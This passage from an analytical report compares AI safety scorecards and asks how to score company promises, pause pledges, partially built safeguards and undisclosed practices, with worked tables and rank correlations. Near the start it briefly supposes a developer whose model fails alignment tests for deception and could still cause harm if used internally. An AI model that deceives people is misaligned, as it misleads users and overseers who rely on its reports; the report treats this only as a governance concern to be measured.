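- **AI Lab Watch, 2024.** Anthropic and the hypothetical developer would both have met the criterion for keeping the best models private or behind an API. But so would a company that offered the same model to every customer through an API on the first day.
- **SaferAI.** A written policy of halting deployment earns credit, while the act of halting earns none.
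- **The White House study.** One of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used covers reports on the adversarial testing behind a deployment decision. A company earns the point for publishing the report, whether it released the model or not.
- **The AI Safety Index.** Restricting Mythos has no indicator of its own, and the Anthropic model in the grading sheets is Opus 4.7. Reviewers could take the decision into account, but they had no instruction to do so.

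There are good reasons to hesitate before adding such a criterion. It could reward a company for training a dangerous model and then restricting it, while giving nothing to a company that never built one. Failed alignment tests are also evidence both that the developer did not train the model to its own standard, which counts against it, and that its checks worked, which counts in its favour.

A company might hold a model back for commercial reasons, such as high running costs or disappointing performance, and describe the delay as a safety measure. Outsiders may never hear about models that companies abandon, so points for withholding models would tend to go to companies that announce their caution. A company can also still use a withheld model internally, where it could do harm if it tends to deceive people.

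A workable criterion would therefore give credit for how the company reached its decision. The company would have to publish the test and the pass mark before it knew the result, then report the result and explain what happened to the model internally. Credit would also depend on whether the company's next model passed the same test at the same pass mark.

Under the current criteria, the hypothetical developer would earn about the same scores for its policies and disclosures if it released the deceptive model on schedule. The AI Safety Index might lower the developer's score later, but only if the deception showed up in a benchmark or a public incident, or if a reviewer happened to learn about the failed tests.

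## Should a promise earn points before it is kept?

Many scorecards give a company some credit for promising to have outsiders test its models, even before any testing happens. SaferAI grades almost only written commitments, the White House study looks for evidence of what companies have done, and the AI Safety Index leaves the choice to its reviewers. The difference has mattered more since 2025, as several leading companies loosened or dropped promises to stop development if it became too dangerous.

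### The arguments for and against credit

The main argument for credit is that a public promise changes what happens inside a company. Anthropic (2026) described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "forcing function" when it announced version 3.0. To comply with its ASL-3 standard, the company developed increasingly accurate filters to block inputs and outputs related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full safeguards in May 2025. It also wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway. But staff can presumably get time and money for a safeguard more easily if the company has said it won't launch without one.

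A promise also gives critics something to hold a company to. The AI Safety Index's reviewers could accuse Anthropic of retreating because it had once made a specific commitment, while Mistral has never published a safety framework that it could be accused of weakening.

Some promises also concern events that haven't happened yet, such as the arrival of a model too dangerous to keep training. If scorers gave points only for stopping training, every company would score zero until such a model arrived.

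When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued against giving points for promises. He called voluntary commitments easily breakable, said that scorers shouldn't trust them, and found it odd that the site gave so many points for lip service. A promise is easy to write, even for a company that never intends to keep it.

Yet Hendrycks also relied on promises in the same comments. He was surprised that Microsoft had scored only 1% for risk assessment because it had signed the White House commitments and so, he reasoned, must be checking for the hazards they listed. Wang and colleagues later looked for public evidence of such checks and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitments. Microsoft may have done the same in private, but its signature was weak evidence that it had.

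### Grading written answers in 2023

On 27 October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared those policies with the 42 practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, published the review. One co-author, Stein-Perlman, launched AI Lab Watch six months later.

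Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for every practice its policy met, 1 for every practice it might have met and 0 for every practice it failed to meet, up to a maximum of 84 points. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. One point was worth about 1.2 percentage points, so a single practice judged as possibly met could account for the gap between OpenAI and both Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

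These scores depended heavily on how well each company answered the government. Anthropic lost points on data controls because it seems to have taken questions about training data to mean only users' data. Amazon's reply was shorter and less detailed than the others. All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which made the reviewers suspect the wording was too vague.

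The review gave more credit for a published commitment than for a plan to publish one. Google DeepMind said it was still preparing its policy on how safeguards would keep pace with capabilities. OpenAI hadn't published its own, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished document. All three lost most of their points in this category. Anthropic did particularly well there because it had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first place therefore depended partly on a document whose best-known pledge it withdrew in 2026.

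### Checking promises against the public record

Wang and colleagues had a harder task in the White House study because they wanted evidence that companies had acted. They first collected each company's main documents, including technical reports, model cards, product policies and bug bounty pages. They then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search service, for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the wording of each indicator. They read the pages it linked to and scored the company on everything they had collected. They warn that companies often take down old documents or bury important ones several layers deep in their websites, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence.

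The scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Signed | Companies and scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 |

The average was 53%. Adobe's 37% is probably a misprint for 50%. The study's ranked list places Adobe among the companies that scored about 50%, and the study's averages for all companies, for the September signatories and for companies outside the Frontier Model Forum are correct only if these scores total four points more.

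The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. If so, some companies earned points for things they would have done without promising anything. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. The researchers recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed as a result.

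The results for particular commitments varied much more than the average suggests:

- **Marking AI-made images and audio** had the highest average, 92%. Many companies met these four indicators only because they made no image or audio models. That was worth 13 percentage points overall, as much as Apple earned on all 30 indicators.
- **Outside reporting of flaws** averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is hard to excuse as secrecy, because a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it.
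- **Security of model weights** averaged 17%, and no company met all three indicators. Anthropic was the only one to mention a programme for detecting insider threats.

The abstract gives the last average as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so together they earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

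Low scores for security are also weaker evidence of broken promises than low scores for bounties. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its weights, and the White House had asked companies to publish information under only one commitment, the one on public reporting. Still, at least one company had documented each of the three security practices, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

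Even this study gave some points for agreements. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven met the next indicator, which required the forum to share information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government by signing memoranda that gave the institute access to their models. A scorer who wants to count only practice still has to decide whether signing such an agreement is enough, or whether the point also requires evidence that the institute used the access.

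### How the pause pledges changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise in the field. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could no longer keep up with its own safety procedures. When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

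Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call the update the most significant yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, the company promises to delay development and deployment in two cases:

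- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

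Both cases cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. Neither covers the situation the company says it fears, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

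Anthropic had loosened smaller commitments before this. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop, arguing that theft by a few insiders added little to the relevant risks.

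OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it can also decide what ends the halt. The AI Safety Index's reviewers object to a different provision, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising and remain more protective than the other developers.

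The reviewers say Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has backslid on its own pause commitments. Under the April 2026 rules in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, each company decides whether to release a model by its own judgement of the remaining risk. Either company could still hold a model back, but an outsider could rarely show that releasing it broke the rules.

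### Why the companies changed their promises

Anthropic says it made the change in response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

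Whether a company reduces risk by pausing alone depends on how many of its users switch to competitors. Suppose its models create risk r per user and its competitors' models create risk q. If a fraction f of its users switch during the pause, total risk falls only if f × q is less than r. If competitors' models are twice as dangerous, the pause helps as long as fewer than half the users switch. This calculation leaves out the research and influence that Anthropic worries about losing, and any pressure on competitors to pause too. But it shows why the argument against pausing alone is weakest when the company is far ahead and its users have no comparable alternative, which Anthropic accepts in its first case for delay.

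Anthropic gave other reasons in February. It said its models had come close to capability thresholds without clearly crossing them, and that it is hard to persuade the rest of the industry to act on a threshold nobody can measure. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to meet the standards for later models. RAND, a research organisation, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

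These are serious reasons, but Anthropic also acknowledged that the race it described had not yet arisen. The AI Safety Index's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither offered to go first. They supported it only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on verifiable terms.

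Some critics felt misled. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses the same phrase. A scorer should therefore have known that either company might change its promises, and could have given them less credit from the start.

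OpenAI then showed that a company can stop some work on its own. On 7 August 2026, it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Other work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as great. It has since argued for common rules because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

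OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A scorer could reasonably credit the company for slowing down before its framework clearly required it to. To judge whether OpenAI kept the promise itself, the scorer would also need to know whether the company had specified its Critical standard by September and what development took place in the meantime.

### What the changes did to the grades

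The Summer 2026 grades show little sign of a penalty for retreating from commitments. Anthropic kept its overall C+ from the previous edition, and its B- for safety frameworks was the best of the nine companies. Meta rose from a D to a D+. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but a new retreat is unlikely to explain the drop because its framework dates from April 2025, before the previous edition.

Anthropic still came first, even though the reviewers' complaint centred on it. They may have lowered its grade for withdrawing the pledge but raised it for other things. They considered its framework the most detailed and credited its new commitment to outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures. The Future of Life Institute publishes one letter grade for the whole domain, so readers can't tell how much the withdrawal affected Anthropic's grade.

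Companies without a framework of their own got a little credit for signing commitments written by others. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had signed a Chinese set from a government research institute, and Mistral the Seoul commitments. One reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba also got a little credit for their safety teams and ended with a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F.

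Giving Mistral this credit is hard to justify. The deadline for Seoul signatories to have a safety framework was the French summit in February 2025, and Mistral still had none in June 2026, so it gained slightly from a promise it had broken. The same commitments are also an indicator under information sharing, so signing them could help a company in two domains.

A rule that gave no credit for signatures could be unfair in another way. American AI companies often make public promises, whereas Chinese companies pay more attention to government standards and draft rules. The institute tells its reviewers that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own promises or those standards and draft rules. Scoring companies on what they do would avoid having to guess.

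### Three rules for scoring a promise

A scorer could give points only for practice, let the points for a promise lapse without follow-through, or also penalise companies that withdraw. Suppose that a scheme gives 10 points for having outsiders test every major model before release. Under the second and third rules, a promise to do so earns 4 points for one year. Under the third, withdrawing it costs 4 points in the following year. A company's scores over two years would be:

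| Conduct | Practice only | Lapsing points | Lapsing points with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises, then tests | 0, then 10 | 4, then 10 | 4, then 10 |
| Promises nothing, then tests | 0, then 10 | 0, then 10 | 0, then 10 |
| Promises, then does nothing | 0, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 4, then 0 |
| Promises, then openly withdraws | 0, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 4, then −4 |

Giving points only for what companies already do is the simplest rule, and it addresses Hendrycks's objection. It works well for outside testing, bug bounties and filters, which a company can start using today, but badly for pause pledges. A company that has committed to pause and one that has refused to would both score zero until a dangerous enough model appeared.

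Points that lapse would give companies a reason to make promises and a deadline for keeping them. Some commitments already come with a date. Mistral's and Z.ai's credit for signing the Seoul commitments would have ended with the French summit. For promises without a date, the scorer could adopt Wang and colleagues' suggestion that companies publish a report, six months after committing, on what they have done.

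A company could renew its points for a pause pledge each year with evidence that it is ready to stop, since the pledge can't expire just because nothing dangerous happened that year. It would name the test that triggers a pause and the person who can order one, then report whether any model had come close to triggering it. OpenAI's account of August 2026 has some of this detail, including the date of its finding on Astra and the training it stopped.

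The argument for a penalty is that removing points later doesn't undo the credit a company has already received. Anthropic's original pledge stood for 29 months, and any scorecard that rewarded it during that time ranked the company above competitors that had been more candid about what they would do. A penalty would also make companies think harder before making promises.

A penalty for withdrawing promises would also lead some companies to promise less, or to make promises too vague to withdraw. In the table, the company that openly withdraws its promise scores 4 points lower than the one that quietly does nothing, even though only the first has told the public. Anthropic could have avoided such a penalty by keeping its pledge and writing the looser standards it decided against. A scorer would also have to decide which revisions to penalize. A company might drop a promise in order to run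 less frequent but more thorough evaluations, which may be an improvement.

The best choice is probably the lapsing rule with one addition. A company that withdraws a promise, or lets it expire without evidence, would lose all its points for it and get none for another promise on the same subject until it had adopted the practice. No company would score below zero for being honest about a withdrawal, but it couldn't regain the same 4 points by rewording its pledge. The scorecard would list the reasons for a withdrawal beside the score, but they wouldn't change it. For example, even if Anthropic was right that pausing alone could do more harm than good, it no longer has the commitment that earned the points.

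## How should a half-finished safeguard be scored?

Many safeguards are only partly in place. A company that promised to filter dangerous requests may do so for biology but not for cyberattacks, or in its own app but not for customers who use the API. Most scorers give partial credit for this, but a score of 50% can represent very different amounts of protection.

### Five kinds of partial measure

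A measure can fall short in at least five ways:

- It covers only some risks or products. Amazon has a tool for checking whether an image carries its watermark, but according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, the tool works only on content from Amazon's own Titan generator.
- The company enforces it weakly. xAI's safety framework has capability thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute reports that no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about deployment. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".
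- The company plans it for a later capability level, such as identity checks that will start once a model can help novices make a weapon.
- It depends on competitors. The institute's reviewers said this of all the developers with frameworks, none of which has to apply its rules strictly if competitors don't do the same.
- It exists, but the company hasn't disclosed it. This is common with security for model weights.

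Gaps in coverage and weak enforcement reduce protection today, and a tester could in principle measure by how much. A planned measure protects nobody yet, though that protection may not be needed yet. A measure that depends on competitors works until one of them cuts corners, which is most likely in a close race. An undisclosed measure may be complete even though the scorer has only partial knowledge of it.

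### One company under four rules

Imagine a company with strong filters against biological misuse, no filters against cyber misuse, and a written plan to check customers' identities. A scorer has one criterion for each of these, with equal weights. Here are plausible results under four scoring rules:

| Rule | Biology filters | Cyber filters | Identity checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
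| Three levels | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Percentage steps | 90% | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| Expert judgement | B-, C and D from three reviewers, each for all three together | | | C- |

The expert grades average 1.9 on the university scale, which is a C- if the scorer rounds down.

Wang and colleagues chose **yes-or-no scoring** for the White House study because narrow questions with two possible answers leave less room for opinion. They concede that this can lose valuable information, but point out that adding up many small indicators gives a finer scale. The result then depends on how the scorer divides the subject into criteria. If one criterion required filters for both biology and cyber, the imaginary company would fail it and score 0%. If the scorer instead counted input and output filters for biology separately, the company would meet two of four criteria and score 50%.

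On a three-level scale, the middle level has to cover everything from a plan to a nearly finished rollout, so a company could spend a year extending identity checks to 90% of its customers without gaining a point. Scorers also disagree about what the middle level means. Half a point for a plan describes the company's progress, but in the 2023 review of six companies' policies by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, one point out of two meant that a company might have met the practice in full, which describes the reviewers' uncertainty.

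SaferAI's seven percentage steps can separate a vague plan from a detailed one. But because SaferAI scores what a company has written, a very detailed plan for identity checks might earn 75% before the company has checked any customers. The imaginary company's total would then rise from 38% to 55% with no change in its safeguards.

**Expert judgement.** *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* gives a C to a framework that satisfies the core aspects of a criterion and a D to one that satisfies the criterion only partially. A reviewer who considered biology the core danger might give the imaginary company a C. Another might give it a D because models can now find and exploit software flaws on their own, which makes the missing cyber filters urgent. Both grades would be reasonable, and Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may find it hard to tell the six tiers apart.

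The number of scoring levels should depend on the evidence. A scorer with test results for a filter can use fine percentage steps. If the only evidence is two sentences in a company's letter, the scorer can't distinguish 25% from 50% and should probably use at most three levels.

### The Brennan Center's review of the election accord

The largest three-level exercise of this kind concerned elections. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord with eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content about elections. These included developing watermarks, assessing their models for election risks and educating the public.

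A year later, the Brennan Center assessed their progress in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three rounds of reports: replies to a letter from US Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates for the accord's website that September, and replies to its own email in December. It rated each company on each commitment in each round, for a total of 24 ratings per company.

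The review's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), counts a commitment as met if the company described ample specific actions covering the commitment's full breadth. It counts a commitment as partially satisfied if the company gave some evidence that fell short of that standard, for example by mentioning a broad initiative without enough detail.

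Google received two different ratings for its public education commitment because it gave more detail in one account than in the other. It told Warner about its election information panels, a €25 million investment in media literacy and its support for a fact-checking fund, and the Brennan Center rated the commitment as met. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the same commitment was rated as partially met. The lower rating is therefore not evidence that Google had done less.

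The Brennan Center added "per self-report" to its two higher ratings because it assumed companies were telling the truth and used no outside information to check them. A company that exaggerated would therefore have scored better than one that gave a modest, accurate account. The center recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits.

The Brennan Center also read commitments more strictly where the accord used binding language, and more leniently where it used phrases such as "this might include". Stelling and colleagues instead give lower scores for discretionary language. Each approach suits its purpose. SaferAI grades the promise itself, so vagueness is a fault, while the Brennan Center graded companies on what they had promised, and a vague promise obliges them to do less. But a company that wanted a good rating under the Brennan Center's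 approach would have had a reason to negotiate for vague wording.

#### Missing reports

Companies that submitted no report in a round were rated "not met" on every applicable commitment. These cases accounted for 65.5% of all "not met" ratings, and the rest came from reports that left out a commitment.

Most of the "not met" ratings therefore reflect missing paperwork, and some went to companies that had reported at least once. Anthropic reported in the first two rounds but didn't answer the Brennan Center's email. It received 12 "not met" ratings out of 24, eight of them for the unanswered email.

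The Brennan Center used each company's best rating from the three rounds as its composite rating. Anthropic's composite has only one "not met", for public education. This method is fair to a company that saw no reason to repeat itself in later rounds. But a company that described a programme in May and closed it in October would have kept its "met".

The Brennan Center marked a commitment "N/A" when it didn't apply to a company. Arm, which designs processors, received this mark on four commitments because it has no platform on which to detect or label deceptive content. Its composite ratings on the other four were one "met", two "partially met" and one "not met". With half a point for each partial rating, that is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Counting the "N/A" commitments as met would raise Arm's score to 75%, and counting them as not met would lower it to 25%. Wang and colleagues in effect counted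 an inapplicable commitment as met when they gave full marks for watermarking to companies that made no images or audio. Leaving such commitments out is better, because a company shouldn't gain or lose points for a product it doesn't sell.

Adobe and Anthropic both had a composite tally of four "met", three "partially met" and one "not met". Adobe's "not met" was on the commitment to assess its models for election risks, which Anthropic had done. Giving half a point for each "partially met" would score both companies at 69%, and someone who saw only the total would not know that Adobe had reported no election risk assessment.

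### When adding up points misleads

A weighted average treats each safeguard as a separate contribution to safety. The main alternative is a weakest-link rule, which gives a group of safeguards the score of its worst member:

S = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose one filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and another stops 20%. Their equally weighted average is 57.5%, and their weakest-link score is 20%. The right score depends on what the filters are for.

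If one filter covers biology and the other covers cyberattacks, the average is better, because most people who attempt one kind of misuse won't attempt the other. If both kinds of attempt are equally common, the company stops 57.5% of them. The average should be weighted by how often people attempt each kind of misuse and how much damage it would do.

If both filters cover biology, but one runs in the company's app and the other on its API, the weakest-link rule is better than averaging. Someone who wants help with a pathogen and is blocked in the app can switch to the API, where the filter blocks only 20% of requests. The average would make the protection against that person look almost three times as good as it is.

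The weakest safeguard also matters when safeguards depend on each other. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting banks' anti-money-laundering checks to AI models for biology. Banks verify customers' identities and then monitor their behaviour. Identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse, and monitoring alone can't connect suspicious activity to a known person.

A company that wants to keep repeat offenders off its service has to notice them and then stop them from returning under another name. If it notices 90% of them but has no identity checks, its average score is 45%, even though everyone it bans can open a new account. If it adds identity checks that keep out half of those it bans, it excludes 45% of offenders overall (0.9 × 0.5). This is slightly below the weaker measure's 50%, so when every step is necessary, the weakest-link score is an upper limit on how well the safeguard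 works. But *Know Your Scientist* also finds some independent value in each layer. Monitoring can still interrupt a dangerous conversation with an anonymous customer, so scoring the pair zero because identity checks are missing would be too harsh for that purpose.

Both the average and the weakest-link score underestimate the protection that backups add. If one filter stops 80% of attacks and a second stops half of the rest, together they stop 90%, but the average is 65% and the weakest link is 50%. The 90% figure assumes that attacks that get past the first filter are no harder than others for the second to catch, but a disguise that fools one filter may well fool the other.

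A weakest-link rule would be useless for a whole scorecard, because all twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on at least one criterion and would therefore all total zero. A better method is to use the rule only within groups of safeguards that an attacker can choose between or that depend on each other, then average the group scores. The imaginary company would score zero under a weakest-link rule because it has no cyber filters. That score is right for a bank worried that hackers might use the model against it, but it ignores what the biology filters prevent.

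### Credit for being ready

Identity checks take away some of customers' privacy, so a company might reasonably wait to introduce them until its models are dangerous. During the launch discussion of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman suggested giving a company the point if it used identity checks. It would also get the point if it said or showed that it was prepared to introduce them and named a threshold for doing so that wasn't too high.

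This is better than giving half a point for a plan. A company whose models are still harmless gets full credit for being ready, while one whose models have crossed the threshold gets nothing until the checks are running. The imaginary company's plan would earn nothing if it had no threshold. If it had one, its score would depend on whether the scorer accepted a statement or wanted a demonstration, such as a trial with a few hundred customers. A demonstration is much stronger evidence, though Stein-Perlman noted that a company that could implement something might still find that difficult to prove.

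The rule works less well for security. The participant in AI Lab Watch's launch discussion who wanted companies to prove that their security works couldn't think of a fully convincing way to demonstrate readiness. That doubt is reasonable. A company that introduces identity checks a week late can still apply them to every customer from then on, but if its security is a week late, it can't recover weights stolen during that week. It also can't put good security in place as soon as a test result arrives, because security involves its buildings, staff, suppliers and hardware.

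The protection that the most capable models need may not exist yet. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes a model that can automate AI research, which might require protections that aren't technically possible today, either security against states or arguments about the model's alignment. Under an if-then commitment, a company that doesn't have these protections stops advancing the model's capabilities until it does. A scorer can't give credit for readiness, but can still assess whether the promise to stop is clear and whether the company has tested for the capability that triggers the promise.

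### Practices that a company keeps private

Wang and colleagues defend scoring an item zero when a company publishes nothing about it. They argue that companies control what they publish, and that most could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. A zero also gives companies a reason to disclose more.

The drawback is that a scorer may present a ranking of companies' openness as a ranking of their safety. Meta earned 20 of the 30 points in the White House study and none of the three points for protecting model weights. If it privately followed all three practices, its real score would be 23, the same as Google's published score. Readers of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* similarly complained that Google's security was better than its score suggested.

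Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on securing model weights, so the Future of Life Institute instead assesses how they evaluate the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids penalizing companies for secrecy, but it also means a company isn't marked down for protecting its weights poorly.

A scorer could instead publish a range. Meta's would run from 67%, if all three undisclosed security practices were counted as absent, to 77%, if all were counted as present. Rankings could still use the lower figure, which would preserve the incentive to disclose, and readers would see how much of the gap between two companies might be due to nondisclosure. The range should include only practices that a company has a good reason to hide, which rules out bug bounties.

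Confidential audits could narrow the range of possible scores. Alaga and colleagues suggest giving a third party access to confidential information and key staff. The auditor could then confirm, for example, that a company has a programme against insider threats without publishing how it works. Scorers would still need to know who chose the auditor and what the audit covered.

### Reducing the effect of opinion

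Having two people score the same item shows how much a result depends on the scorer. In the White House study, the two scorers agreed 76% of the time. Each item had only two possible scores, and 53% of the final scores were positive. Two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 76% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The scorers disagreed mainly because the commitments were ambiguously worded and companies published different amounts of detail.

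The Brennan Center's appendix gives no such figure, and SaferAI's reviewers only checked scores that a colleague had already assigned. Checking helps catch mistakes and inconsistencies, but it is a weaker test than independent scoring, because a reviewer who sees a score of 50% and the argument for it may be less likely to think of 25%.

More graders would help with letter grades. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying more than 20 experts where possible and reporting how widely their grades vary. If the experts then discuss their grades, some may move towards the most prominent person's view rather than the best-argued one.

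Published reasons let readers find errors that an agreement rate can't reveal. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions with its scores. The Brennan Center's tables also include reasons, so readers can spot a mismatch between a rating and its reason without going back to the company's letter. The Brennan Center rated Adobe's letter to Warner "met" for engaging with civil society, but the comment below the rating criticises the company for naming no specific collaborators and engaging only indirectly.

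Companies can also correct a scorer. The Brennan Center emailed 27 companies to ask what they had done on each numbered commitment, and 12 replied. Amazon described its watermarks for images and video and its tests of its new Nova models, so the Center raised two of the company's ratings from "partially met" to "met". Such replies make scores more complete, but they favour companies with staff to write them, and a scorer who doesn't check them is still grading what the company says about itself.

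Asking companies directly may also reveal little that is new. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues used only public documents and say their findings largely agree with the magazine's. The companies may have had little more to report, or may have told the magazine only what they were already willing to publish.

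## Do the scorecards agree with one another?

The main schemes largely agree on which companies lead, but not on how well the leaders are doing. The table gives the overall scores of companies covered by at least two safety schemes. The Future of Life Institute used evidence up to June 2026, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored frameworks from before February 2026. The AI Lab Watch scores date from July 2025, and the White House study covers disclosures through 2024.

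| Company | AI Safety Index (A = 4.0) | SaferAI (%) | AI Lab Watch (%) | White House study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34 | 27 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33 | 17 | 83 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20 | 21 | 77 (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21 | 5 | 67 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16 | 3 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | – | 1 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18 | 3 | 73 |
| Amazon | – | 18 | – | 67 |
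| Nvidia | – | 16 | – | 50 |
| Cohere | – | 8 | – | 43 |

SaferAI updated the ratings on its website in July 2026, so its current figures may differ from the published study's.

Anthropic's results range from 27% to 80%, with a C+ and a 34% in between. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each scheme counts as full marks. The White House study scored companies on whether they had documented practices they had already agreed to, while SaferAI compared their policies with risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

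The schemes also differ on how far ahead the leader is. Anthropic's score is 1.2 times Meta's in the White House study, 1.6 times at SaferAI, two times in the AI Safety Index and more than five times on AI Lab Watch.

### Agreement on the order

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

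Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's ranks in the two schemes. The AI Safety Index, SaferAI's study and AI Lab Watch have five companies in common. The index and SaferAI rank them the same way, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24), or 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 between the index and AI Lab Watch, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap places, and 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

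With only five companies, a random ordering has a 14 in 120 chance of correlating with a given ranking at 0.7 or higher. The agreement also depends heavily on Anthropic coming first and xAI last. For the three companies in between, the correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is −0.5. The correlation of about 0.86 between SaferAI's study and the White House study is somewhat firmer evidence of agreement, because they share eight companies.

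Different dates don't explain the remaining disagreement. The Future of Life Institute published an edition of its index in July 2025, the same month as AI Lab Watch's scores. The two had a correlation of 0.89 across the six companies they both covered, but they still disagreed about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about Meta and xAI.

### Scope, measurement and weights

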